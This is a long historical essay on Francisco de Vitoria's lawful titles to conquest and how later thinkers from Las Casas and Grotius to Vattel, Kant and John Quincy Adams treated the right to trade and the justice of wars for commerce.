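| May foreigners rescue innocents? | Yes, even if the victims consent | Yes, according to Koskenniemi | Yes, but it gives no property | Yes, according to Koskenniemi |

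### What Vitoria could have replied

Cano's comparison with Alexander is the strongest objection to Spain's actual position, but it is compatible with Vitoria's theory. Vitoria had made the title depend on the visitors doing no harm, so he could agree that conquerors have no claim to hospitality. Allemann also stresses that Vitoria allowed only a defensive war against Indians who acted out of fear. Vitoria might have added that carrying weapons does not make a man a conqueror, since any merchant who crossed the Atlantic needed some. That argument is fair for a trading ship, but it would not justify what Cortés and Pizarro did.

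Molina's objection is more serious for the theory, because it would hold even if every Spaniard in America had been an unarmed merchant. Vitoria's first answer would be that the division of the earth had left harmless travel and trade open to everyone. But Molina gives a different account of that division, and Vitoria cannot show that his own is correct.

Vitoria has a better answer to Molina in his rule that a prince may not forbid his own subjects to trade. Molina treats a community and its rulers as a single owner. But a ruler who closes a market may be stopping an Indian weaver from selling his own cloth to buy Spanish iron, a freedom that belongs to the weaver. This is a good objection to treating a country as a private estate. It does less to justify a Spanish war, because the weaver then has the strongest complaint, and Vitoria let foreigners fight on behalf of another ruler's subjects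 over far graver matters, such as unjust killing and the persecution of converts.

Vitoria's rule that a prince with a doubtful claim may not attack the party in possession also supports Molina's position. If learned theologians could not agree that foreigners had a right to use another people's harbours and markets, the right was doubtful, and a king who followed Vitoria's rule could not have gone to war for it.

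## How the arguments were used in Spanish debate and policy

In 1550 Charles V ordered new conquests to stop while a committee of theologians and jurists met at Valladolid to consider whether Spain could lawfully make war on the Indians, to bring them under its rule, before anyone had preached to them. The crown never asked its theologians to settle whether foreigners had a right to trade. Vitoria had died in 1546, but his lawful titles were the best arguments the defenders of conquest had, and the critics of conquest needed to answer them.

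### Sepúlveda borrows the titles

Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar and translator of Aristotle, had defended the conquest in a Latin dialogue, *Democrates secundus*. Theologians at Salamanca and Alcalá advised against printing it. Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes (2023) write in *The Defence of the Book, On the Just Reasons for War* that he suspected Las Casas of organising the opposition, and that he wrote a shorter defence answering seven objections in the scholastic style that theologians preferred. Many of the men he had to persuade were Vitoria's colleagues and pupils, so it helped him to claim Vitoria as an ally.

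Sepúlveda gave four main reasons for war: the Indians were unfit by nature to govern themselves, they committed crimes against nature such as cannibalism, they sacrificed innocent people, and conquest would help to convert them. Vitoria had accepted war to rescue victims and left guardianship undecided, but he had rejected war to punish sins against nature. He had allowed force to protect preaching only against people who obstructed it, whereas Sepúlveda wanted to subdue the Indians first so that preachers could work safely. Sepúlveda could therefore quote Vitoria accurately on the rescue of victims, but to justify war for conversion he had to drop Vitoria's requirement that the Indians had obstructed preaching.

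### Las Casas and the suppositions

Sepúlveda and Las Casas did not debate face to face. Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes (2023), in *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation*, explain that Sepúlveda spoke first, in the session of August and September 1550, and did not hear Las Casas, who read at great length from his Latin *Apologia*. Domingo de Soto summarised both speeches for the committee, and Sepúlveda used this summary to write answers to twelve of Las Casas's objections. Las Casas wrote twelve much longer replies in time for the second session, in April and May 1551. He had the exchange printed at Seville in 1552, and Sepúlveda then denounced the book to the Inquisition.

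Las Casas addressed Vitoria's authority in chapter 56 of the *Apologia*. He praised the first part of Vitoria's lecture, which had refuted the bad titles. But he said that the titles Vitoria considered lawful rested on suppositions, most of them false, because Vitoria had relied on what the plunderers of the Indies told him. He added that Vitoria had been a little careless about some of these titles because he wished to soften what the emperor's party had found harsh.

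This fairly describes how Vitoria wrote, and Las Casas, who had spent decades in the Indies, could claim to know that the conditions were unmet. But if the objection is only that the facts were wrong, anyone could still invoke the titles in a case where the conditions were met. Some ruler might really have expelled a harmless friar, for example, and Las Casas would then have needed another argument.

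Abril Castello (1987), in *Las Casas contra Vitoria, 1550-1552*, reads Las Casas's chapter 56 as an outright rejection of Vitoria's lawful titles as grounds for war, and thinks the break with Vitoria was deeper than the French historian Marcel Bataillon had allowed. The remark about false suppositions would not prove this by itself, but Soto's summary provides stronger evidence. In it, Las Casas holds that the Indians could close their country to Christian preaching "by common consent of all the individuals", which Vitoria had denied.

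Soto kept his own views out of most of the summary, but here he objected that Las Casas had confused forcing the Indians to let missionaries preach, which many theologians considered lawful, with forcing them to come and listen. Vitoria had made this distinction, so on preaching at least, Soto sided with Vitoria against Las Casas, the Indians' most committed defender.

Las Casas stayed closer to Vitoria's principle on human sacrifice. He accepted that everyone has a duty to protect the innocent, but argued that war was the greater evil and that Spain should avoid it by any means it could. He made a similar point in the first of his twelve replies, where he answered Sepúlveda's claim that the purpose of war was to subdue the Indians rather than to destroy them. Las Casas asked how many people Sepúlveda would allow to be killed, robbed and driven into the mountains, and "where exactly he would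 draw the line". Vitoria had required proportion only in general terms and had not asked for such an estimate.

In the same reply, Las Casas addressed Sepúlveda's use of the Old Testament. God had ordered Israel to destroy the peoples of Canaan, who were idolaters, and Sepúlveda inferred that Christians could subdue idolaters elsewhere. Las Casas answered that a command limited to one group leaves the general law in force for everyone else. Deuteronomy also told the Israelites to offer peace to distant cities and not to abhor an Egyptian, though Egypt was full of idols. He concluded that Israel could fight peoples outside the Promised Land only when they had also harmed it. Vitoria had made a similar argument about Canaan, so Las Casas was defending the first half of Vitoria's lecture while attacking the second.

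### The papal grant survives the debate

Vitoria's conclusion that the pope could not give away the Indies had little effect at Valladolid, where Sepúlveda and Las Casas went on arguing about what Alexander VI's grant allowed. In April 1551 Sepúlveda asked to address the committee again, mainly to dispute Las Casas's reading of the bull. Glanville and colleagues conclude from Sepúlveda's later account that the committee heard him. Las Casas still told the committee that the kings of Castile had a "true title", which they could establish only by peaceful preaching.

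Las Casas then changed his mind about how much authority that title gave the king of Castile. He had held that once the Indians became Christians they had to accept the king as their supreme lord. Abril Castello compared the original manuscript of the twelfth reply with the version printed in September 1552, and found that Las Casas had corrected it by adding that if baptised Indians refused this lord, it did not follow that Spain could make war on them. In a later letter to Bartolomé Carranza, Las Casas explained that the king could become their lord by making a treaty with the native rulers. The king would swear to preserve their liberty, lordships and reasonable laws, and they would swear to obey his just commands.

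Scholars disagree about how far this took Las Casas. Urdanoz, in *Las Casas y Francisco de Vitoria*, maintains that Las Casas treated the papal grant as Spain's only valid title until he died. Abril Castello quotes a late text in which Las Casas says that the pope cannot give the kings of Spain a title either, because nobody gives what he does not have. That text supports Abril Castello's reading, at least for Las Casas's last years. Both agree that Las Casas ended by giving the Indians more power to refuse than Vitoria had. Urdanoz complains that he let them bar Spaniards from entering, trading, residing or mining without permission, as if they were absolute states free to cut the natural ties between nations. But this complaint is persuasive only to someone who already accepts Vitoria's right of communication. Molina, who did not favour absolute isolation, would soon defend much the same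 power for a people's rulers.

The committee never issued a joint verdict. The Council of the Indies spent years asking the committee's members for their opinions, but only one survives. Its author, a Doctor Anaya, approved of conquest to spread the faith and stop sinful practices, provided that it was for the good of the Indians and not for gold. Vitoria had set roughly the same condition on guardianship, though with more hesitation. Meanwhile Pedro de Valdivia went on fighting in Chile despite the order to stop, and in 1556 the crown again allowed expansion. The suspension is good evidence that theological doubt could influence the king, though Valdivia's defiance suggests that royal orders had little effect in Chile.

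### "Pacification" in the ordinances of 1573

On 13 July 1573 Philip II issued 148 ordinances on discovery, settlement and pacification, which Juan de Ovando, president of the Council of the Indies, had done much to shape. Del Vas Mingo (1985), in *Las Ordenanzas de 1573, sus antecedentes y consecuencias*, regards ordinance 29 as perhaps the most important, because it officially replaced the word "conquest" with "pacification". She reads the ordinances as a compromise between those who wanted to enter new lands by force and those who wanted to send only missionaries. Several of them repeat instructions the crown had sent to the viceroy of Peru in 1556, including a ban on carrying off Indians as slaves, even those who were already slaves of other Indians.

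Philip made unlicensed discovery a capital offence. He told governors to learn about neighbouring peoples without sending soldiers, and explorers to travel with interpreters, churchmen and goods to trade. As translated in Ministerio de la Vivienda's *The Laws of the Indies* (1973), the rules required a new town to stand on vacant ground that Spaniards could occupy without harming the Indians, or on ground the Indians had freely agreed to give up. Settlers were to build the town first, then find out who the local lords were, win their friendship through trade without showing greed for their possessions, and make alliances with them. Only after that would the preachers begin, and they were not to start by condemning the Indians' vices or taking away their idols.

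The sequence resembles what Vitoria had asked of merchants, who had to show by words and conduct that they came in peace. But the ordinances do not name him, and Las Casas had argued for peaceful persuasion for longer and more insistently, so the resemblance is weak evidence of Vitoria's own influence. Vitoria also considered trade a right, whereas in the ordinances it is a means of making friends, and the articles on trade contain no permission to punish a people that does not want it.

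Ordinance 136 dealt with Indians who opposed a settlement. It required the settlers to explain that they did not intend to harm anyone or take anyone's land, and to seek the Indians' consent through clergy and good interpreters. If the Indians still refused after repeated appeals, the settlers were to build the town anyway, "without taking what belongs to the Indians" and without doing more harm than was needed to protect the town.

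This rule is stricter than Vitoria's lecture about war but looser about settlement. Vitoria would eventually have let the Spaniards seize cities and depose rulers, but Philip's order allows them only to defend the town. However, Vitoria's traveller was a guest in someone else's country, while Philip's settlers brought their own council and magistrates. Ordinance 13 required explorers, on stepping ashore, to take possession of every land they reached in the king's name, with the proper ceremonies. Vitoria had denied that arriving in a land gave Spain any right to take possession of it. It is also unclear how settlers could found a town against the inhabitants' will without taking anything from them. The land might count as vacant because nobody farmed it, but Soto had argued that a people's undivided land still belonged to them.

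The next ordinance makes the friendship look less voluntary. It told settlers to keep the Indians out of the town until the houses and defences were ready, so that the Indians would then see that the Spaniards had come to stay and be too afraid to offend them. A chief who then made an alliance would have been in much the same position as the Indians whose supposed choice of the Spanish king Vitoria had dismissed.

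Del Vas Mingo also notes that the later articles provided for keeping the sons of chiefs as hostages while they received religious instruction. This provision reminds her of a story the chronicler Fernández de Oviedo told about the *Requerimiento*. Oviedo said he had suggested to his commander that they put the document away until they had an Indian in a cage, who could learn it at leisure while the bishop explained it.

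### What changed on the ground

Del Vas Mingo calls the advance of 1573 more formal than real, based on the crown's contracts with expedition leaders. The new policy did change these contracts. After 1573 they required leaders to obey the ordinances and no longer used the word "conquest". Their purpose shifted towards founding towns, and they included long lists of the livestock, tools and medicines that settlers had to bring.

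The rewards for leaders hardly changed. They could still distribute land and Indian tribute, and for ten years they usually paid the crown only a tenth of the gold they found. Ordinance 84 even offered a successful leader the prospect of a marquis's title and perpetual vassals, which the crown had seldom promised before. A leader who expected vassals had a strong motive to find that the Indians had resisted him. The war against the Chichimecas continued in northern Mexico. In 1595 Esteban Rodríguez de Figueroa obtained a contract to "pacify" Mindanao, in the southern Philippines, and he died attacking it the next year.

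The number of contracts fell towards the end of the century. The ordinances may have restrained expansion, or there may have been less left that an investor would pay to reach, since Spain already held the richest and most populous parts of the Americas. The decline alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Other historians are more favourable. Alvira and Cruz Prados, in *Naturaleza y cultura en la determinación del derecho*, count Valladolid among many such meetings from 1504 onwards, and credit the meetings with laws that increasingly protected the Indians and set stricter conditions on force. Koskenniemi calls the Salamanca scholars' influence on colonial law undeniable, though he also cites the colonial officials' formula "I obey but do not comply". These judgments concern the law, so they are compatible with del Vas Mingo's. Showing that the doctrine changed conduct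 would require cases in which Spaniards who could attack and wanted to held back because they thought it would be wrong.

### A plan to invade China

The best candidate for a war justified by Vitoria's titles is an invasion of China that Spain never carried out. In the 1580s some Spaniards in Manila wanted Philip II to send an army there. The Ming government restricted the entry of foreigners, and its officials had detained or sent away friars who landed without permission. Vitoria's titles fitted these complaints better than they had fitted the conquest of Mexico, because China was a state that did turn peaceful visitors away.

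In 1583 Bishop Domingo de Salazar, who had studied at Salamanca and admired Vitoria, collected sworn testimony in Manila about the obstacles that Chinese officials put in the way of preaching. He wrote to Philip that the king could lawfully send a force to remove these obstacles, although he also wrote that year that nearly all writers condemned the American conquests. The testimony clearly reflects Vitoria's doctrine, which required proof of a wrong to justify force, whereas a conqueror relying on the papal grant would have needed no witnesses.

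In 1586 an assembly of Manila's officials, clergy and leading citizens approved a larger plan, which called for ten or twelve thousand soldiers from Europe and several thousand Japanese and Filipino auxiliaries. The assembly sent the Jesuit Alonso Sánchez to Spain to argue for the plan. He travelled by way of Mexico, where he met José de Acosta, a fellow Jesuit who had spent about fourteen years in Peru. In March 1587 Acosta wrote two papers against the war.

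Acosta accepted that a prince could in principle have just cause for war against a people that shut out harmless foreigners or obstructed the Gospel, but he denied that Spain had such a cause against China. He argued that the Chinese had reason to be wary of Europeans who arrived with weapons and had taken other people's countries, and that Spain had not exhausted peaceful means. An invasion would also kill great numbers of people and make Christianity hateful to the survivors. Vitoria had likewise argued in his lectures that fear could excuse a people's resistance, that persuasion must be tried first, and that a lawful war may still be wrong if it hinders conversion.

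The facts supported Acosta. The Jesuits Michele Ruggieri and Matteo Ricci had been living in southern China with official permission since 1583, so the country was not closed to preachers willing to learn the language and ask permission. Chinese merchants sailed to Manila every year, and the Portuguese traded from Macau. China refused trade and preaching only on terms that the Spaniards chose. If a ruler may set terms, as Vitoria's example of French merchants suggests, this refusal was a poor ground for war.

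A learned and humane bishop, who had condemned what Spain did in America, used the titles to argue for invading China, which had not attacked Spain. He did not have to distort Vitoria, as Sepúlveda had, because he could point to an actual refusal. Acosta could use the conditions on the titles to reply, but only because he was willing to judge the Chinese government's motives generously, and the king had no obligation under the doctrine to prefer Acosta's judgment to the bishop's.

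It is harder to say whether the argument prevented the war. Philip heard Sánchez but sent no army. In the summer of 1588 he lost much of the Armada he had sent against England, and after that he could hardly have spared ten thousand men for the Pacific, whatever his theologians thought. By 1590 Salazar had turned against the plan and admitted to the king that he had been wrong about the Chinese. His reversal is better evidence that someone who took the conditions seriously could change his mind because of the facts, though it came after the plan had failed.

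### The title in the code of 1680

The crown kept citing the papal donation despite the theologians' arguments. In its 1680 code of laws for the Indies, quoted in *Defending Empire*, the king is lord of the Indies "by donation of the Holy Apostolic See and other just and legitimate titles". Del Vas Mingo thinks the mention of other titles acknowledges the long debate. She is probably right, since a crown fully confident in the donation would not have needed other titles.

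The code does not list these "other titles". The compilers had plenty of material, since the jurist Juan de Solórzano Pereira had devoted two books of a Latin treatise to the titles in 1629 and condensed the discussion to four chapters in the Spanish version of 1647. Leaving the titles unnamed benefited the king. Each of Vitoria's titles depended on something the Indians had done or agreed to in a particular place, so an official who cited one could be asked for the evidence. Nobody could test unnamed titles in this way, or say which provinces they covered and what Spain would have to give back if they failed.

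## The right of commerce in later theories of the law of nations

Spain's rivals rejected the papal donation, but they too wanted to trade in the Indies. Pagden argues in *Las bases ideológicas* that by the eighteenth century Vitoria's right of natural society and communication was the only secure ground left from the Spanish debate. The jurists who took it up had to decide whether a people may refuse to trade, and whether anyone may force it to trade if it refuses without good reason.

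### A war for trade that wins no territory

Alberico Gentili, an Italian Protestant who held the chair of civil law at Oxford, discussed the Spanish conquest in *De iure belli* ("On the Law of War") in 1598. *Francisco de Vitoria and Alberico Gentili on the Juridical Status of Native American Polities* (Grant, 2019) explains that Gentili often cited Vitoria with approval and rejected many of the same legal titles to conquest. He argued that difference of religion did not justify the war and that America was not vacant merely because Europeans had not known of it. In his view, settlers could take ownership of uncultivated land and improve it, but they remained under the local prince's jurisdiction.

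Gentili agreed with Vitoria that the Spaniards had a right to trade and could enforce it by war if necessary. But he held that such a war could not give them a title to rule, and he accused Spain of aiming "not at commerce, but at dominion". In the case of the forty merchants and the closed market, the king of Spain could have reopened the market by force, but the refusal would not have entitled him to the town.

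Gentili also gave the host more freedom to restrict trade. A people could ban goods that it thought harmful or impious without wronging foreign merchants, as Sparta had done under Lycurgus. Grant adds an example from Gentili's own time, Elizabeth I's 1571 ban on importing Catholic relics into England. Strangers could not dispute these bans, because they had "no licence to alter the customs and institutions of foreign peoples". Vitoria had expected a host to have a reason that visitors could assess, whereas Gentili let the host's opinion settle the matter, at least for particular goods.

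Grant thinks Gentili was mainly worried about Europe. If Spain could not use religion or trade restrictions as grounds for conquering Mexico, it could not use them against Protestant England or the Dutch rebels either. This helps explain why Gentili, after defending the Indians' right to their own customs, ended the first book of his treatise by approving the war against them. He had read that they killed men to eat them and had sex with animals. He wrote that anyone could make war on people who did such things, and that such people had no rights under the laws of war.

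Vitoria had allowed force to save the victims of such practices but not to punish the practices themselves. Grant traces the difference between Vitoria and Gentili to their views of authority. Gentili recognised no authority above sovereign princes, so he relied on a law that nature had planted in everyone, and he classed those who broke it with pirates. Vitoria thought people could be ignorant of parts of natural law through no fault of their own. Under Gentili's theory, a Mexican prince could ban Spanish wine, but he would lose all protection of the law if Spaniards judged his people's customs unnatural. Grant notes that few founders of colonies went as far as Gentili.

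### A trading company's case against Portugal

Hugo Grotius turned the right of commerce against Portugal, which then had the same king as Spain. James Brown Scott describes the origin of Grotius's *The Freedom of the Seas* in his introduction to the English edition (1916). Jacob van Heemskerck, a captain of the Dutch East India Company, captured a Portuguese galleon in the Straits of Malacca. Some members of the company refused their part of the prize, and others sold their shares. The company engaged Grotius, who wrote a long treatise defending the capture. In the peace talks of 1608, Spain tried to make the Dutch give up their trade with the Indies, and at the company's request Grotius published one chapter of the treatise as *Mare liberum*, "The Free Sea". According to Liberty Fund's *Grotius & the Freedom of the Seas*, he left out any mention of the captured ship.

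Grotius argued that no country produces everything its people need, so nature intends people to trade, and that under the law of nations anyone may trade with anyone. He held that Portugal had no title to the East Indies by discovery or by the pope's gift, as Vitoria had argued about Spain in America, and that it could not own the ocean. Portugal therefore had no right to stop the Dutch from buying pepper from a ruler who wanted to sell it. Because buyer and seller both wanted to trade and an outsider prevented them, the Dutch could assert their right without overriding any host's wishes.

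Grotius also claimed more than the Dutch needed. He cites Vitoria in *Mare Liberum* for the view that the Spaniards would have had just grounds for war if the Indians had really kept them from travelling, sharing in common things or trading. He thought these grounds more plausible than the ones Spain had given. On this reasoning, an Asian ruler who closed his port to the Dutch gave them just grounds for war, as did the Portuguese who blockaded it.

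Grotius also extended the right to wage wars of redress, which Vitoria had reserved for princes and complete communities, to private parties. According to Liberty Fund, the chapter that became *Mare liberum* originally argued that the capture of the galleon was just even if the war was private. A company of merchants could therefore enforce the right of commerce without waiting for a king's council to examine the cause.

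Grotius was more cautious in his main work, *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). He held that people have a right to buy necessities at a fair price from those who can spare them, but no right to make anyone buy from them. He traced the right to buy to the origin of property. In a passage that Tyler reprints, he says that people gave up common ownership by agreement, "either expressed, as by a division, or implied, as by occupation". He assumed that they had meant to depart as little as possible from natural fairness, and so had left everyone a way to obtain what he needed.

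By 1613 the Dutch had a monopoly of their own to defend in the Spice Islands, where they were keeping English merchants out. Grotius went to London that year to negotiate over the islands, and the English quoted *Mare liberum* against him. He replied that the island rulers had promised to sell only to the Dutch in return for protection against the Portuguese. Molina had counted breach of an agreement as a just cause of war, so contracts of this kind could be as dangerous to a weak people as a general duty to trade. In 1621 the company conquered the Banda Islands, where the inhabitants had kept selling nutmeg to other buyers, and killed, enslaved or drove out most of them. Koskenniemi regards the language of property and contract, more than any claim to territory, as the Salamanca school's main legacy to European empire. The Banda contracts are a good example, though it is doubtful whether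 the islanders agreed to them freely or understood their terms.

### The host as judge

Samuel Pufendorf criticised Vitoria by name in 1672 over his first lawful title. He denied that the natural fellowship of human beings took away an owner's final say over whether to share his property. He thought it crude to give strangers an unlimited right to travel and settle without asking how many were coming, what they wanted and how long they meant to stay. In his view, a people ought to be kind to harmless strangers but could decide for itself how far that kindness should extend.

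He took a similar view of trade. Humanity requires people to supply what others need to live, but a merchant who is refused luxuries, or the chance of a profit, has no grounds for complaint. Molina had reached much the same conclusion at the end of the previous century.

Pufendorf also rejected two of Vitoria's premises. In *The Law of Nature and Nations*, he denies that there is "any positive law of nations proceeding from a superior". If he was right, no majority of mankind could have made a law obliging the Indians to admit foreigners against their will. He also held that the earth had at first belonged to nobody, rather than to everyone jointly, so strangers had no original share in other people's countries to reclaim. Vitoria could still have argued from friendship and humane treatment, but for Pufendorf these arguments established duties that nobody could normally enforce by war. Pufendorf's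 books were widely read, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Freiherr von Pufendorf* credits him and his translators with much of the vocabulary used to discuss international affairs in the eighteenth century.

In his *Law of Nations* (1758), Emer de Vattel accepted more of Vitoria's premises than Pufendorf had. Its second book, *Of a Nation Considered in Its Relation to Others*, begins with a time when people held the earth in common and took what they needed. He argued that the introduction of property could not deprive people of every means of meeting their needs, and that commerce became the means. One country has corn, another pasture, a third timber and metals, and each can put its land to the best use if it can count on buying the rest. Vattel concluded that nations have a duty to trade with one another.

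Vattel held that a nation's duty to trade gives other nations only an "imperfect" right. The holder of a perfect right may use force if someone violates it, while the holder of an imperfect right may only ask. Vattel derived the distinction from the independence of nations. A nation should decline trade that would harm or endanger it, and because it has no superior, only the nation itself can judge whether a particular trade would do so, and it need not give anyone its reasons.

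Vattel gives the example of a nation that runs short of corn and asks a neighbour to sell it some. The neighbour must decide whether it can spare the corn without risking a shortage of its own, and the first nation has to accept a refusal. Russia had recently helped Sweden when famine threatened, but had refused to let other powers buy corn in Livonia, a Baltic province, because it needed the corn itself. Even an unreasonable refusal, he says, would not be an injury, though the nation refusing would be acting badly.

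Vattel agreed with Vitoria that a ruler ought normally to trade, but denied that refusing without cause is a wrong that can justify war. He said that the Spaniards who attacked the Indians for refusing to trade were hiding "their own insatiable avarice". In Vattel's theory, the refusal would have given Spain no cause for war even if its merchants had been harmless and the Indians' reasons had been poor.

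Vattel kept the part of Grotius's argument about willing traders. The Portuguese had no right to keep other Europeans from trading with Indian rulers who welcomed them, and Vattel thought their violence was a just cause of war. A nation that wanted a secure right to another's trade could obtain one by treaty. He made an exception for a nation in absolute want of food, which could take provisions from neighbours who had a surplus but would not sell it at a fair price. This exception is hard to apply because the neighbours may disagree about how much they can spare. Few European merchants in America or Asia could have invoked it.

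Vattel also rejected the view of Gentili and Grotius that sovereigns may wage war to punish cannibalism and other grave crimes against nature, even when the crimes do not affect them. He argued that the right to punish comes only from the right to protect one's own safety, so only an injured party has it. He feared that Grotius's doctrine would give fanatics and ambitious rulers endless pretexts for war, and he applied the same objection to Europeans who claimed to have conquered America in order to civilise and convert it.

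Vattel let each nation judge for itself whether it had fulfilled its duty to trade, and he accepted that nations would sometimes abuse this freedom. He says in his preface that other nations must tolerate even conduct that conscience condemns, so long as it does not infringe their perfect rights. They could still criticise a nation that refused to trade, or refuse to trade with it in turn. He thought this better than letting every nation inspect and regulate the others.

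### Kant's right to visit

The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant defended a narrower right in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that a people may not treat a stranger as an enemy if he arrives in their country peacefully, but may turn him away if this would not destroy him. They would therefore have to shelter a shipwrecked crew, but not a merchant with a sound ship and enough food for the voyage home. Kant called this a right to visit, and said that a right to stay as a guest would require a special agreement.

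In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, published two years later, Kant added that visitors may offer to trade but may settle only by contract, and that they may not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance when making one. He required a contract even where the inhabitants were herders or hunters who used large open tracts, as many American peoples did. This gave such peoples more security than Vattel's standard of civilisation had.

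Like Vitoria, Kant started from the common possession of the earth. Because the earth is a globe, people cannot spread out for ever and must eventually put up with one another, and at first nobody had a better right than anyone else to be in a particular place. From this Kant inferred a right to approach other peoples and make them an offer, whereas Vitoria had inferred a right to enter their country, live there, trade and dig for gold. Kant defended the narrower right even though he hoped that commerce would gradually bring distant peoples into peaceful relations.

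Kant kept the right narrow partly because of what Europeans had done with a wider one. He wrote that the trading states of Europe treated visiting a country as equivalent to conquering it. In India they had brought in soldiers on the pretext of setting up trading posts, and oppression, famine and war had followed. He therefore thought China and Japan had been wise to restrict such visitors. China allowed Europeans to approach but not to enter the country, and Japan admitted only the Dutch, whom it kept apart from its people like prisoners.

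Vitoria had excused the Indians' fear of the Spaniards as an honest mistake, whereas Kant treated the conduct of earlier visitors as a good reason for restricting later ones. Such restrictions burden innocent merchants, but they lose only an opportunity, while a people that admits the wrong visitors may lose its country. In the same essay, Kant barred states from interfering by force in one another's constitution and government, which rules out the replacement of rulers that Vitoria had allowed.

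### Adams on the war with China

On 22 November 1841 John Quincy Adams, a former president of the United States, lectured in Boston on the war Britain was fighting against China, now known as the First Opium War. The Massachusetts Historical Society's *A barren island with hardly a house upon it* recounts that he had defended the African captives of the ship *Amistad* before the Supreme Court earlier that year, and that the crowd probably expected another speech against slavery. Adams instead told them that Britain had "the righteous cause", though he knew that most Americans disagreed. The London *Morning Post* had printed the lecture by 18 December, when *The Spectator* reported on it.

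In his *Lecture on the War with China*, Adams derived the right of commerce from property. People who own the fruits of their labour may exchange them, he argued, and because exchange is the best way to fulfil their duty to promote one another's happiness, commerce is also a duty. He accepted Vattel's general duty to trade, but argued that if a nation may exclude any branch of trade it considers harmful, it can keep adding exclusions until no trade remains. He said that China had long done this. He wanted each nation to give its neighbour's interest the same weight as its own.

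This is a fair criticism of how much discretion Vattel gave to nations, but Adams's own theory had a more serious difficulty. He said that the duty to trade rested entirely on the Christian command to love one's neighbour, and that the Chinese, who were not Christians, did not consider themselves bound by it. Trade with them was therefore a matter of agreement, which either side could refuse out of self-interest. This reasoning should have led him back to Vattel's conclusion, but he also called China's policy an "enormous outrage upon the rights of human nature" and hoped that Britain would end it.

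Adams agreed that a nation may ban goods that harm it, and gave opium as his example. That rule entitled China to seize the opium that British merchants were smuggling in, so he had to show that Britain was fighting over something else. He compared the seizure to the destruction of the tea in Boston harbour, which he regarded as an incident in the quarrel that led to the American Revolution, not its cause. He said the cause of the war was the kotow, the ceremonial prostration before the emperor, by which he meant China's demand that foreigners approach it as inferiors.

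Adams's main evidence was the treatment of Lord Napier, whom Britain sent to Canton in 1834 to superintend its trade. As Adams tells it, the governor would not accept a letter from Napier and insisted on petitions delivered by Chinese merchants. Napier refused to leave and called up two frigates. The governor then suspended British trade, and Napier withdrew to Macao, where he died.

The episode supports Adams's claim that Britain had a grievance about its status, but it is poor evidence that China refused to trade. British merchants had done business at Canton under these rules for more than a century, and Adams complained that Europeans had submitted to them for profit. The Repository, the missionary journal that reprinted the lecture in 1842, agreed that China had no right to shut itself off from mankind. But in a note in *Positions of the British and Chinese Forces*, its editor called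 opium "the great proximate cause" of the war and doubted that the war could have arisen without the smuggling.

At one point Adams proposed to separate the question of right and wrong from whether either party could compel the other to do right. This distinction is essential to Vattel's theory, on which a nation may be wrong to refuse trade and still be free to do so. To justify a war, Adams needed to show both that China was wrong and that Britain had the right to force it to change.

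Vattel and Kant both began, like Vitoria, with an earth that people had once held in common, and Vattel agreed with Adams that nations ought to trade. These beliefs did not lead either of them to approve of war against a people that refused to trade. The danger comes from the further premise that a refusal wrongs the visitor, who may then judge whether the host had a good reason and use force if he decides it did not. Exceptions for harmful goods do little to protect a weaker host when the stronger side also decides what the dispute is about, as Britain could in 1839. Limits on wars for trade are not enough either if foreigners may punish a people for its customs, as Gentili's approval of the Spanish conquest shows.

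John Palfrey, editor of the *North American Review*, had suggested that Adams write about the war for his magazine. When Palfrey saw the text, he questioned whether China's policies, even if unsocial and selfish, justified military action, and the magazine never printed it. The war ended in August 1842 with the Treaty of Nanjing, which required China to open five ports to British trade, cede Hong Kong and pay six million dollars for the opium it had seized. Gentili thought that a nation could fight for the right to trade, but he would not have allowed Britain to take Hong Kong.

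## Whether Vitoria protected the Indians or licensed conquest

Vitoria's lecture has had admirers and accusers for centuries. Boast's *The "Spanish" Origins of International Human Rights Law* sorts the rival histories of Vitoria and Las Casas into groups because they are so numerous and differ so sharply. Whether Vitoria protected the Indians is hard to settle partly because the question can be about what he meant to do, what his rules allowed, or what others did with them, and the answers may differ. For example, a theologian who hated one war could write a rule that justified another, and a conqueror could quote that rule while breaking it.

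### The founder of a humane law of nations

The historian Andrew Fitzmaurice, in a collection edited by Beneyto and Corti Varela, traces praise for Salamanca back to the seventeenth century, and Pagden's introduction to the volume gives examples. Samuel Johnson said in 1763 that he loved the University of Salamanca because it had told the Spaniards that their conquest of America was unlawful. A century later, John Stuart Mill thought that the Spanish authorities had tried to protect the natives because they listened to the theologians. Johnson was wrong about Vitoria's lecture, because Vitoria rejected seven arguments for Spanish rule but accepted seven others in principle and never said whether the facts supported them.

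Lawyers took an interest in Vitoria once international law had become a profession. Koskenniemi dates the profession's beginning to 1873, when a group of European liberals founded the Institut de droit international. They condemned Spain for its cruelty in America but supported the new European empires, and some advised King Leopold of Belgium on his ventures in the Congo. In the 1880s the Belgian legal historian Ernest Nys drew attention to Salamanca theologians whom his colleagues could admire because they had criticised the conquest.

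James Brown Scott, an American lawyer who had assisted Secretary of State Elihu Root, made the fullest case for Vitoria in English. In *The Spanish Origin of International Law* (1934), he presented Vitoria as a conscientious man who had turned against his own country's excesses for the good of humanity. Mantilla (2021) writes in *Francisco de Vitoria's Normative Ideas and the Beginnings of International Law* that scholars in Spain had been calling Vitoria the founder of international law since the 1910s. They had a national motive, since portraying Vitoria as humane helped to answer the "Black Legend" of Spanish atrocities.

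The lecture gives Scott good support. Vitoria denied that the pope or the emperor could give America away, applied the same law to Christians and pagans, and told his own king that reports of massacres had put his title in doubt. But Scott was also enthusiastic about arbitration and the League of Nations, and Vitoria offers little support for either, because he made the injured prince the judge of his enemy instead of leaving the dispute to a third party.

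Pagden objects to the word "founder". He says that Vitoria took his terms from scholastic theology and Roman law, and that modern international law has different aims. He instead credits Vitoria with turning a body of moral arguments into a set of legal rights. That was a considerable achievement, but not necessarily good for the Indians, because when hospitality is a legal right rather than a moral duty to be kind to strangers, the stranger's king may enforce it.

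### Equal reason and equal duties

The most influential case against Vitoria is made by Anghie (1996) in *Francisco de Vitoria and the Colonial Origins of International Law*. Anghie agrees with Scott that historians can trace international law back to Vitoria, but argues that it grew out of colonial conquest. Anghie belongs to Third World Approaches to International Law, a school of lawyers who study how the law has treated the countries that Europeans colonised.

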